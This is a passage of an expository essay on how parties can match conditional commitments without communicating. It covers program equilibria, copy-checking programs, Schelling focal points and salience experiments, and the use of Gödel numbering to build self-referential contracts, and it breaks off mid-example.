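# Focal points and Gödel numbering as ways to match commitments without communication

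## Why commitments have to match

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes one party's action depend on another party's commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives two everyday examples. A shop that advertises that it will match any competitor's price ties its price to its rivals' advertisements. Each side of a legal contract promises to honour it on condition that the other side promises the same. Such commitments can let parties cooperate even when each would gain by cheating the other, but only if the commitments fit together. Parties who cannot talk beforehand have no obvious way to make them fit. Focal points and Gödel numbering may help. A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. A Gödel numbering assigns a unique whole number to every text in a formal language, and anyone can recover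 the text from its number. This lets a commitment refer to its own wording.

### Games and equilibria

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own payoff by changing only their own action.

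In a coordination game with several equilibria, the players do well only if their choices belong to the same one. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses the Battle of the Sexes as an example. Two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose *a*, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1; if both choose *b*, the payoffs are reversed. Rubinstein observes that the payoffs alone do very little to settle what each player should choose. Player 1 cannot choose sensibly without knowing how player 2 analyses the game, and vice versa.

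The Prisoner's Dilemma poses a different difficulty. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a choice between taking 1 for yourself and giving 3 to the other player. Giving counts as cooperating and taking counts as defecting, which produces these payoffs (player 1's comes first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
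|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gains 1 by defecting whatever player 2 does, getting 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same goes for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players know that mutual cooperation would give them 3 each instead of 1.

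### Commitments that depend on commitments

Kalai and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for each player to promise to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both keep the two promises, so the promises don't determine which one occurs. If one player commits to match and the other to mismatch, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. In their retail example, two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, but two prices can't each be $50 below the other.

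They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action. An advertisement must then set a definite price for every advertisement the rival might post. They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone, while flexible lawyers are aggressive towards everyone except other flexible lawyers, with whom they cooperate. If the lawyers know each other's types, two spouses who both hire flexible lawyers get cooperation in what would otherwise be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither gains by hiring anyone else. The example is easy partly because there are only two kinds of lawyer and everyone can tell them apart.

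A program game replaces the lawyers with computer programs. Each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the text of the other program as its input and outputs an action in the original game, and the players then get the original game's payoffs. Suppose player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, and write *p*(*q*) for the action that *p* outputs after reading *q*. Player 1's payoff is then

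u₁( *p*(*q*), *q*(*p*) ).

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can raise their own payoff by replacing only their own program. This makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*. The formula contains *p* twice because replacing player 1's program can change both player 1's action and player 2's, since *q* reads the new text. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches changes only their own action, which is why defection always pays.

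The programs also have to finish running. Two programs that each simulate the other before deciding would never stop, so the rules must either exclude such programs or assign them a default action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows both approaches, with defection as a possible default.

### The copy-checking program

The simplest program that achieves cooperation cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished paper in 1984. Howard found it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's result only as the article was going to print. Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, following Howard, and Tennenholtz made it the starting point of his theory in 2004. Its names include MIRROR, CliqueBot and Cooperate with Copies.

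When both players submit this program, the two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's program finds a difference and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so player 1 has no reason to change, and by the same argument neither does player 2. Neither player can get the 4 that the ordinary game gives for defecting against a cooperator, because any program that defects against the copy-checker must differ from it, and the copy-checker then defects too.

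Howard applies this to a tournament in which every entrant meets every other once. Five entrants always defect and five are copies of the copy-checker. In Howard's version mutual cooperation pays 2, and the defectors finish on 9 points each and the copy-checkers on 13. With the payoffs in the table above, the copy-checkers would reach 17. But if each copy-checker had an extra space in a different place in its code, they would all defect on each other and finish on 9, like the defectors.

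Howard argues that the two programs need to share only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could check that part of each other and differ in everything else. This is his answer to the objection that two identical programs are really one player, so that no game takes place between them. Commitments also don't have to be identical to match, as long as each meets the condition in the other. Howard points out that one could write two different programs, each of which cooperates with the other and not with a copy of itself.

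The cost of a mismatch is easy to read off. Let A and B be two wordings of the copy-checker, alike in every respect that their authors care about:

| | Player 2 submits A | Player 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 submits B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination game. The copy-checker removes the temptation to cheat, but the players now have to choose the same text. A player who submitted A against B would have got 3 by submitting B, but if both players switched for this reason, their texts would still differ. If two willing players choose the same text with probability *p*, each can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. When their texts differ, each gets 2 points fewer than from cooperation, but neither is open to exploitation, because each still gets the 1 point that mutual defection would have given.

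Two players who both submit "always defect" are also in a program equilibrium. So reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible, but it is not the only stable result.

### What "without communicating" means

If the parties could talk first, the problem would almost disappear. As Oesterheld tells Filan, one player could propose a program and ask the other to submit the same one. The problem is hard when they write independently, perhaps at different times. Here, "without communicating" means that the parties cannot talk before they write, exchange drafts, or revise after seeing what the other has written. Each commitment can still read the other when it runs, and both parties know the game and the rules for submitting programs.

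This is stricter than the setup in some experiments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote Python programs for repeated program games of ten rounds, and before each new round a model could inspect the code its opponent had submitted in the previous one. Players who can do this can adjust to each other's wording over time, while players who write once, in isolation, have to match on the first attempt.

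If the parties' commitments can never read each other, *q* in the formula above outputs the same action whatever *p* is, so changing one's program no longer has the second effect. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if programs receive no information about each other, the outcomes of the pure equilibria (those in which no player randomises over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The same result holds with partial information if each player can switch to a program that takes any action they like and still looks the same to the other side, since a program cannot react to a difference it cannot detect.

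Some people have argued that such parties should still cooperate, just by reasoning about each other. Howard traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and cites Douglas Hofstadter's version of 1983. The argument is that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, much as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so both should cooperate. The usual reply is that a player still scores 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. People have long disputed whether one player's choice can be evidence about the other's, and whether that should count. Howard deliberately avoids this dispute by replacing the people with programs. A program can check how alike the players are by reading the other's text, so it doesn't need a theory of their similarity.

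The two situations also differ in the payoff after a mistake. A player who cooperates based on reasoning alone and is wrong about the other player gets 0, while a player who submits the copy-checker gets at least 1 even if the other player's program has a different text.

### Four things that may have to match

Rubinstein sums up the copy-checker's rule as "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", where C means cooperate. Whether two parties who have never spoken can cooperate under this rule depends largely on what "like me" requires.

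The players first need a common language. Tennenholtz has them write in an "agreed-upon" programming language and gives a player whose program breaks its syntax a very low payoff. The rules therefore include a prior agreement that parties who have had no contact may lack. A program in Python never has the same text as a program in Lisp, however similar the players' intentions. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) loosens the requirement by letting players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model then interprets.

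The encoding is a separate rule that turns a text into whatever the check compares, such as a string of bytes or a number. Howard credits Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. These numbers only help if both players number texts in the same way. Otherwise, the same program gets two different numbers, and a check that compares them fails even though the texts match.

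The parties may need to match the text of their commitments or only the behaviour. Oesterheld gives Filan two examples of how easily a match of text can fail. One programmer might leave an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that treat any two opponents alike if they act alike. The copy-checker cannot benefit from an opponent's flexibility. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, it defects against all four of the more flexible cooperative programs considered, and they defect against it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* recounts that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, analysing that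 code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

Finally, the players have to commit to the same outcome. Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proves that an equilibrium exists for every feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit them to by punishing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a pair of programs under which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the second player expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the first expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Both do better than 1, so neither will break the arrangement.

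Suppose each party writes a commitment to the version that favours itself. Even if they share a language, an encoding and a template for the program, their programs differ in the line that states the target. Each program therefore classifies the other as a deviation, and both players get 1. Comparing the programs' behaviour instead of their text would not help, because the programs require different outcomes. The parties also have opposed preferences over the target, as in the Battle of the Sexes, whereas neither has any reason to care about differences in spacing.

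## How people choose the same option without talking

Two willing players who write copy-checkers face a coordination game, because neither cares which wording they choose as long as both choose the same one. People often do well at such games. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. He can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will. Schelling thinks they will probably find each other anyway, because each will think of a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

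### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he calls an "unscientific sample". In the best known, two people have to meet in New York City on a certain day, but nobody has told them where or when. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling admits that the choice of station may reflect the respondents' home in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

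In the other puzzles, people also won by giving the same answer as their partners:

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, and receive it if everyone names the same sum | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
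| Split $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 split it equally |

Schelling thinks these answers take imagination as well as logic. Logic helps people choose the number 1, but usually they first need the imagination to notice some feature of the situation. One of the puzzles asked people to vote for whichever candidate they expected to win a second ballot. In one version, Jones and Robinson had tied on the first ballot. Schelling expected the tie to cause trouble, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

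An option also has to be unique. Schelling asked people to imagine that they had parachuted into an area and had to find a partner who had the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, 11 people went to the house, where they would all have met, and four went to four different crossroads. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. Even if houses are the most noticeable things on a map, two people who each go to one of three houses have only a one in three chance of meeting if none of the houses stands out.

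### Measuring agreement

The share of people who give the most popular answer is an imperfect measure of coordination, because each person needs to match one particular partner. The coordination index measures this directly. Suppose *n* people answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*. The index is

C = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / ( *n*(*n* − 1) ).

The agreement rate within a group is the probability that two different people drawn at random from it gave the same answer. If ten people choose among three options and split 6, 3 and 1, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of people, of which 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree. The agreement rate is therefore 36/90 = 0.4, only a little higher than the 1/3 expected from random choice, even though six of the ten people gave the same answer.

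*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the index to compare language models with people, and also multiplies it by the number of options so that random choice scores 1 however many options there are. The group of ten then scores 1.2. Schelling's heads-or-tails answers have an index of (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) ≈ 0.75, or 1.5 after the adjustment. In the grid puzzle, the 24 people who chose the upper left square alone bring the index to about 0.34. People agreed less often on the grid than on the coin, but they beat chance by much more, since two people who tick squares at random agree only one time in 16.

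### Precedent and convention

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's analysis in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both found the line engaged, and if both waited, neither got a call. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back, though having the other person ring back would have worked just as well. Lewis counts this rule as a convention because everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do. This is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden credits David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) with many of the key ideas in the modern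 theory of convention.

Lewis treats precedent as one source of salience, meaning that an option can stand out because people chose it last time. But precedent requires more shared knowledge than other kinds of salience do. Heads can stand out to two strangers the first time they play, while a precedent helps them only if both know what happened before and each can count on the other to know it.

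People also have to see the new case as the same as the old one. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine a couple who have agreed to meet at the main entrance if they lose each other while shopping, and who then lose each other in a shopping centre with two main entrances. People long ago settled which side of the road to drive on, a problem with the same structure as choosing between two entrances, but the driving convention doesn't help the couple choose. Some feature of the old case has to strike both people as the one that carries over, so precedent depends on salience. Sugden's title makes the stronger claim that salience alone is enough to ground inferences from past cases.

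Parties who have never dealt with each other and write their commitments only once have no precedents of their own. They can still use a precedent from the wider culture, such as a well-known example program that both have probably read.

### Why choose the obvious option?

The fact that an option stands out isn't by itself a reason to choose it. When two people try to match by each saying heads or tails, each does best to say whatever they expect the other to say, and matching on heads pays the same as matching on tails. For this reason, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden describe coordination games that people play only once as a puzzle for game theory.

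*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes several meanings of salience. An option has primary salience for you if it comes to mind first. It has secondary salience if you expect it to come to your partner's mind first. *Choosing in a Large World* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2018) illustrates the difference with a Parisian who has to meet someone in Paris at noon. They may first think of the restaurant where they usually have lunch. If they learn that the other person is also a Parisian, but a stranger, they would do better to go to Châtelet–Les Halles, the main commuter station, because a stranger is more likely to think of it.

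In Schelling salience, the players look for a selection rule that would lead them to the same choice if both followed it. One such rule is "write the smallest positive whole number", which leads to 1 even if 1 is nobody's favourite number and nobody thinks it is anybody else's.

Primary and secondary salience fit an account in which people reason about each other in levels. A level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind, without trying to coordinate. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses the option that partner is most likely to pick. If the only aim is to match, a level-2 player, who expects a level-1 partner, chooses the same option as a level-1 player, and so do players at every higher level. Cognitive hierarchy theory is a version of this account in which each player expects a mixture of lower levels.

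Schelling salience fits team reasoning better. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?" They look for the rule that would work best for the pair, then do their part. This explains why someone would skip their favourite number and write 1. But that choice makes sense only if the partner also thinks as a member of the team and arrives at the same rule, so team reasoners still need a shared view of the options.

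In many games the two accounts lead to the same choice. Suppose there are two options, and matching on one gives each player 10, matching on the other gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives nothing. A team reasoner chooses the option worth 10 because it is best for the pair. A level-1 player who expects the partner to choose at random also chooses it, because it yields 5 on average and the other option yields 0.5. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need games in which the two accounts lead to different choices.

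### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Mehta and colleagues gave the same questions to two groups. The 88 people in the picking group simply answered them. The 90 people in the coordinating group tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. These were some of the most common answers:

| Question | Picking group | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
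| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

Primary salience alone can't explain the second column of answers. If people who wanted to coordinate had written whatever came to mind, the two groups would have looked alike. The coordinating group mostly moved towards the answer that was already the most popular for the flower and the coin, but it moved to a different answer for the year, the number and the colour. The improvement was large. On the number question, the people who wrote 1 contribute about 0.16 to the coordinating group's index, while those who wrote 7 contribute about 0.01 to the picking group's.

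Level-by-level reasoning could still explain the switch from 7 to 1 if people had wrong beliefs about each other. Someone who mistakenly thought that most people would pick 1 when asked for any number would have written 1 to match them. To measure these beliefs, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden added a third task to the picking and coordinating tasks in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), in which some people had to guess what someone in the picking task had chosen. Aharon and colleagues describe the design as having 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham, with around 50 participants.

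One question offered Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. The most common choice was Jaguar among the pickers, Ferrari among the guessers and Ford among the coordinators. If the coordinators had reasoned level by level from the guessers' beliefs, they would have chosen Ferrari. Ford makes sense because it is the odd one out, an ordinary make listed with three expensive ones. Few people would name it as their favourite, but "choose the odd one out" is a good rule for two people to share.

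One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, while the other fitted cognitive hierarchy theory better. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context. This makes coordinating harder than either account alone suggests, because a player who picks the odd one out will fail to match a partner who picks the expected favourite.

### Grouping options that look alike

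Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics turn the point about uniqueness into a formal procedure. In their main example, four people sit around a table with four identical objects on it. Each chooses one, and everyone gets $12 if all four choose the same object. Each player first asks a different consultant for advice. A consultant can label the objects A, B, C and D, but the other consultants may attach the letters differently, so "choose A" is useless advice. The consultants can only recommend choosing at random, and the players then agree with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. If one object visibly differs from the rest, every consultant can identify it and all four players can choose it.

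The general method starts by grouping the options. Two options belong to the same group if swapping them would change neither the payoffs nor the frame, which is the players' shared description of the options. A recommendation must give every option in a group the same probability, treat interchangeable players alike and be a Nash equilibrium. If two players both choose at random from the same group of *k* options, they agree with probability 1/*k*, so they are certain to agree if that group has only one option.

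An option's uniqueness can matter more than its payoff. Suppose two players each earn $12 if they both choose the same one of three objects, $5 if they both choose a fourth, and nothing otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the three $12 objects, so choosing among them at random earns each player $12 × 1/3 = $4 on average. The players do better by choosing the $5 object, which both can identify because it is the only one with that payoff.

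Which option people choose depends on how they describe the options. Suppose two players see two red circles, a red square and a blue circle, and win if they choose the same token. The square stands out if they describe the tokens by shape, but the blue circle does if they describe them by color.

| What both players notice | Groups | Choice | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four tokens | Any token | 1/4 |
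| Colour | Three red tokens; the blue circle | Blue circle | 1 |
| Shape | Three circles; the red square | Red square | 1 |
| Colour and shape | Two red circles; the red square; the blue circle | Red square or blue circle | 1/2, if both choose between these at random |

Players who notice both colour and shape do worse here than players who notice only colour, because they see two unique tokens instead of one. Players do even worse if one notices only colour and the other only shape, because they choose different tokens every time, while two players who noticed nothing would agree a quarter of the time.

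Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics regard this as unavoidable. A more detailed frame breaks more symmetries, which leaves more acceptable recommendations to choose from. The players then need a further rule, called a meta-norm, to select one. It might be a rule about payoffs, such as taking the outcome that is best for everyone, or a familiar ranking of labels, such as putting heads before tails. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics count an option as a focal point only if the frame and the meta-norm together single it out. They assume that the players share a meta-norm and don't investigate which ones people actually hold.

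### The minimum ambiguity rule

In *Interpretation, Coordination and Conformity*, Hosni (2009) proposes a rule, developed with the logician Jeff Paris, for two players to choose the same option without any ranking of the labels. His example is two robotic rovers on Mars that have lost contact and can restore it only by going to the same place. The rule represents each option as a string of 0s and 1s, where each position records whether the option has a certain property. The players may see the positions in different orders, and one player's 0s may be the other's 1s, so a useful rule can't depend on the order of the positions or on which value is written as 1.

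Hosni gives the example of the set 0001, 0100, 0110, 1111 and 0010. Swapping the second and third positions turns 0100 and 0010 into each other and leaves the other three strings unchanged. No other rearrangement, with or without exchanging 0s and 1s, gives back the same set. So the players can't tell 0100 and 0010 apart, while 0001, 0110 and 1111 are each in a group of their own.

Each of these three strings is a natural choice, but a player has no basis for preferring one, and a like-minded partner might choose another. The rule therefore merges them into a group of three, which leaves the pair 0100 and 0010 as the smallest group. Both players choose at random from that pair and agree with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 if they chose among the three unique strings and 1/5 if they chose among all five.

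In the general version, the starting group S₀(*f*) of an option *f* contains every option that *f* can turn into when a rearrangement maps the whole set onto itself. At each step *m* + 1, groups of the same size merge if that size is at most *m* + 1, and larger groups stay as they are. An option's ambiguity is the size of its group once the groups stop changing, and the players choose at random among the options with the lowest ambiguity.

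The rule can fail to eliminate any options. When players consider both the colour and shape of the four tokens, it first merges the red square and the blue circle into a pair. That pair is the same size as the pair of red circles, so the rule merges the two pairs, leaving the players to choose among all four tokens. Hosni accepts that some coordination problems are too unclear for players to narrow their choice to one option.

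People might well do better than the rule on Hosni's own set. Many would probably choose 1111, the only string that repeats a single digit, and two people who did so would agree every time. The symmetry requirement allows this choice. Hosni reports a theorem that, for any selection made up of whole starting groups, such as 1111 alone, some rule makes that selection and treats rearranged versions of the problem alike. Symmetry therefore narrows the possible rules but leaves more than one, and the two rovers meet at a place chosen by minimum ambiguity only if both use that rule.

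### Has the problem only moved?

A sceptic can object that this explains very little. The players who had to choose the same token now have to choose the same description, and the rovers that had to choose the same place now need the same rule. If they need a further rule to choose that rule, the problem never ends. Any choice can also be called salient after people make it. Larrouy and Lecouteux raise the related worry that, apart from a few formal attempts, game theorists have left salience loosely defined and used it as an ad hoc explanation.

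Moving the problem from choosing a token to choosing a description can still make it much easier. Suppose each player decides at random whether to go by colour or by shape. They agree half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they choose among four tokens at random. With a thousand tokens, of which only one is blue and only one is square, they still agree half the time using colour or shape, but only one time in a thousand choosing tokens at random. This works because people consider far fewer descriptions than there are options. It would fail if every possible description counted equally, since one can invent a description for any token that fits only that token.

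People can reuse descriptions and rules even when the options are new. Two people may never have seen these particular tokens, but both have often used colour to tell things apart, and "choose the odd one out" applies to cars as well as tokens. Precedent can therefore establish a rule that applies to options neither person has seen before.

It is fair to call salience an ad hoc explanation when someone names the focal point only after seeing the answers. This criticism is weaker against experiments like those of Bardsley and colleagues, in which researchers could identify the odd one out beforehand and people could have ignored it. In one of the two experiments, the answers fit the rival account better.

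On Larrouy and Lecouteux's account, the regress stops because people who live under the same norms and conventions come to see situations in similar ways before they start to reason about each other. They don't claim that two perfectly rational strangers with nothing in common would choose the same description, and none of these replies shows that they would. How well this works depends on whom a person is trying to meet. Someone meeting a colleague they regularly have lunch with can go to their usual restaurant, but waiting at the Eiffel Tower is safer if they don't know whether to expect that colleague or a foreign tourist.

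## How Gödel numbering lets a commitment refer to itself

Suppose two parties have each decided to cooperate only with a commitment like their own. The obvious way to write this down is circular. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) illustrates the problem with American state taxes. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state, provided that their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Imagine two states, A and B, that both want such an arrangement. If B exempted A's residents unconditionally, A would have no reason to exempt B's, so B needs a law that exempts A's residents only if A has a law like B's. Written out in full, B's law exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state, and so on without end.

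One could avoid the endless law by adding the word "reciprocal" to the list of allowed contracts. Each state would either choose a fixed tax rate or sign the contract called "reciprocal", and the rules of the game would grant both exemptions if both states signed it. Mutual exemption would then be an equilibrium, but Peters and Szentes find this unsatisfactory because someone has to build the desired result into the rules by listing the contract that produces it. The endless law still isn't on the list, although a state that could pass it would be offering reciprocity. The list also has to grow with every new arrangement. For A to grant a full exemption and B a partial one, they need two new words, each defined in terms of the other. Parties who cannot talk would also have to share the list.

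Peters and Szentes instead fix a language once and allow any contract that a player can write in it as a finite text. They show that such a language already contains contracts that have the same effect as the word "reciprocal". *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) contrasts this approach with work that avoids the regress by restricting which contracts the players may choose.

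### Turning texts into numbers

The language is that of arithmetic, which can describe numbers but not texts. A Gödel numbering gets round this by giving each text a number. Take a toy language with three symbols, and number them 1 for "=", 2 for "0" and 3 for "x". The text "x = 0" then becomes the sequence 3, 1, 2. To turn the sequence into a single number, use its entries as powers of the first three primes:

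2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 8 × 3 × 25 = 600.

Factoring 600 gives three 2s, one 3 and two 5s, which recovers the sequence 3, 1, 2 and so the text "x = 0". The order of the symbols matters, since "0 = x" has the number 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Two texts can never share a number, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. No symbol may have the number 0, because adding that symbol to the end of a text would leave the text's number unchanged.

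The toy code gives a text of a hundred symbols a number with more than 200 digits, but this doesn't matter for the theory. It also leaves gaps. No text has the number 10, because 10 = 2 × 5 skips the prime 3. Peters and Szentes want every whole number to stand for some text. Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-reference Upfront*, describe a simple code that achieves this by listing all texts from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and numbering each text by its place in the list.

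### Contracts as functions of numbers

A contract can now take the other contract's number as its input. We write [*c*] for the number of contract *c*. If the players submit *c*₁ and *c*₂, player 1 takes the action *c*₁([*c*₂]) and player 2 takes *c*₂([*c*₁]).

Peters and Szentes allow every contract that is a definable function. A function *f* is definable if some formula of arithmetic with two blanks, φ(*a*, *b*), is true exactly when *b* is the value of *f* at *a*. Their example is the function that gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The formula is

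(*b* = 0 or *b* = 1) and there is a whole number *z* such that 2*z* = *a* + *b*.

For *a* = 7, the formula is true if *b* = 1, because 8 is even, and false if *b* = 0. If 0 stands for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the formula is a contract. Its signer cooperates with opponents whose contracts have even numbers and defects against the rest. It is a poor contract, but it specifies an action against every possible opponent, including one whose contract is nonsense, because even a nonsensical contract has a number.

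Computer programs don't quite do this, because some never stop. Peters and Szentes consider it arbitrary to allow only programs that always stop, so they widen the class to definable functions. No computer can calculate some of these functions, but the contracts Peters and Szentes use to sustain cooperation are all computable.

### Why a contract can't simply name its own number

In this setting, the simplest conditional contract is *c*ₙ, which cooperates if the other contract's number is *n* and otherwise defects. One might try to reach reciprocity by starting with K₀, the contract that always cooperates, then writing a contract that targets K₀'s number, then another that targets that contract's number, and so on.

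K₁ cooperates only with K₀, K₂ cooperates only with K₁, and so on. A player can write each of these because the previous contract's number is already known. But no contract in this sequence cooperates only with copies of itself. Two copies of K₁ defect on each other, since neither is K₀. When K₂ meets K₁, K₂ cooperates and K₁ defects. K₁ and K₀ do cooperate with each other, but a player facing K₀ would gain by defecting.

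The players need a contract whose target is its own number, so that [*c*ₙ] = *n*. In the toy code, extended with symbols for digits and the rest of arithmetic, no such contract exists. Suppose *n* has *d* digits and the rest of the contract takes up at least ten symbols. The whole text then has at least *d* + 10 symbols, so its number is at least the product of the first *d* + 10 primes. The last *d* of these primes are each at least 31, so the contract's number is greater than 31 to the power *d*. Since *n* is less than 10 to the power *d*, the contract's number is always larger than its target.

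Peters and Szentes say only that this problem has no solution "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. Grabmayr and Visser prove that direct self-naming fails in any code that gives every expression a larger number than any of its parts, if the language writes *n* as 0 with *n* successor signs in front. That numeral contains *n* smaller numerals, each with its own number, so its number is at least *n*, and any formula that contains it has a number larger than *n*.

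The result changes if the language writes numbers in a form of binary, which is more compact. Grabmayr and Visser then build a code that keeps the rule about parts but lets the blank in any formula be filled with the completed formula's own number. They list the formulas in stages, padding the list with plain numerals until it reaches position 16, 32, 64 or a later power of two. There they place a formula with that number written in its blank. So a fixed target can work, but only in a code designed for the purpose.

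### Inserting a template's own number

Peters and Szentes use a method that doesn't depend on such an arrangement. It needs one operation on numbers, *d*(*x*), which decodes *x* into a text, writes the number *x* wherever that text has a blank, and gives the number of the resulting text. They write this as [⟨*x*⟩⁽ˣ⁾], where ⟨*x*⟩ is the text with number *x*.

The toy code shows how it works. The text "x = 0" has the number 600, and x is its blank. Writing 600 in the blank gives "600 = 0". If the digit 6 is symbol number 4, this new text is the sequence 4, 2, 2, 1, 2, and its number is

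2⁴ × 3² × 5² × 7¹ × 11² = 3,049,200.

So *d*(600) = 3,049,200. By a standard result in logic, a formula of arithmetic can define this operation, so a contract can use it.

The self-referential contract now takes four steps:

1. Write a template T with a blank *x*: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is *d*(*x*); otherwise defect."
2. Work out the number of T, and call it *t*.
3. Write *t* in the blank. The result is a contract, K: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is *d*(*t*); otherwise defect."
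4. Work out *d*(*t*). Decoding *t* gives T, and writing *t* in T's blank gives K, so *d*(*t*) is the number of K.

K therefore cooperates only with K. It avoids the earlier difficulty because its text doesn't contain its own number. The text contains only *t*, the number of the template, and instructions for calculating K's number from *t*. The template isn't a contract, since its blank leaves the target open, but it is a text and so has a number.

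If both players submit K, both cooperate. K defects against any other contract, because that contract has a different number. Both players submitting K is therefore an equilibrium, for the same reason as with the copy-checking program.

Cooper and colleagues describe the copy-checker as comparing its opponent with "this program", and the construction gives "this" a meaning. Grabmayr and Visser, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, note that standard arithmetic has no word like "this".

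A program that can print its own text, called a quine, does the same job. It stores a copy of its instructions with a gap in them, then fills the gap with that copy to produce its complete text, which it can compare with the opponent's. Peters and Szentes describe this construction as essentially identical to theirs and point out that Anderlini (1990) and Canning (1992) had already used such machines in game theory. If the rules give each program its own text along with the opponent's, it can compare the two without this construction.

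### Two contracts that name each other

Commitments that match often have to differ, as when one state grants a full exemption and the other a partial one. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) gives an example with two firms and one consumer. The consumer is equally likely to be type A, who values firm 1's product at 9 and firm 2's at 8.5, or type B, whose values are reversed. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the firms simply set prices, their joint profit is at most 2. Together they would earn 9 if each charged 9 and sold to the type that prefers its product.

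Two contracts achieve this. The consumer sends each firm a message about their type, and the prices are as follows:

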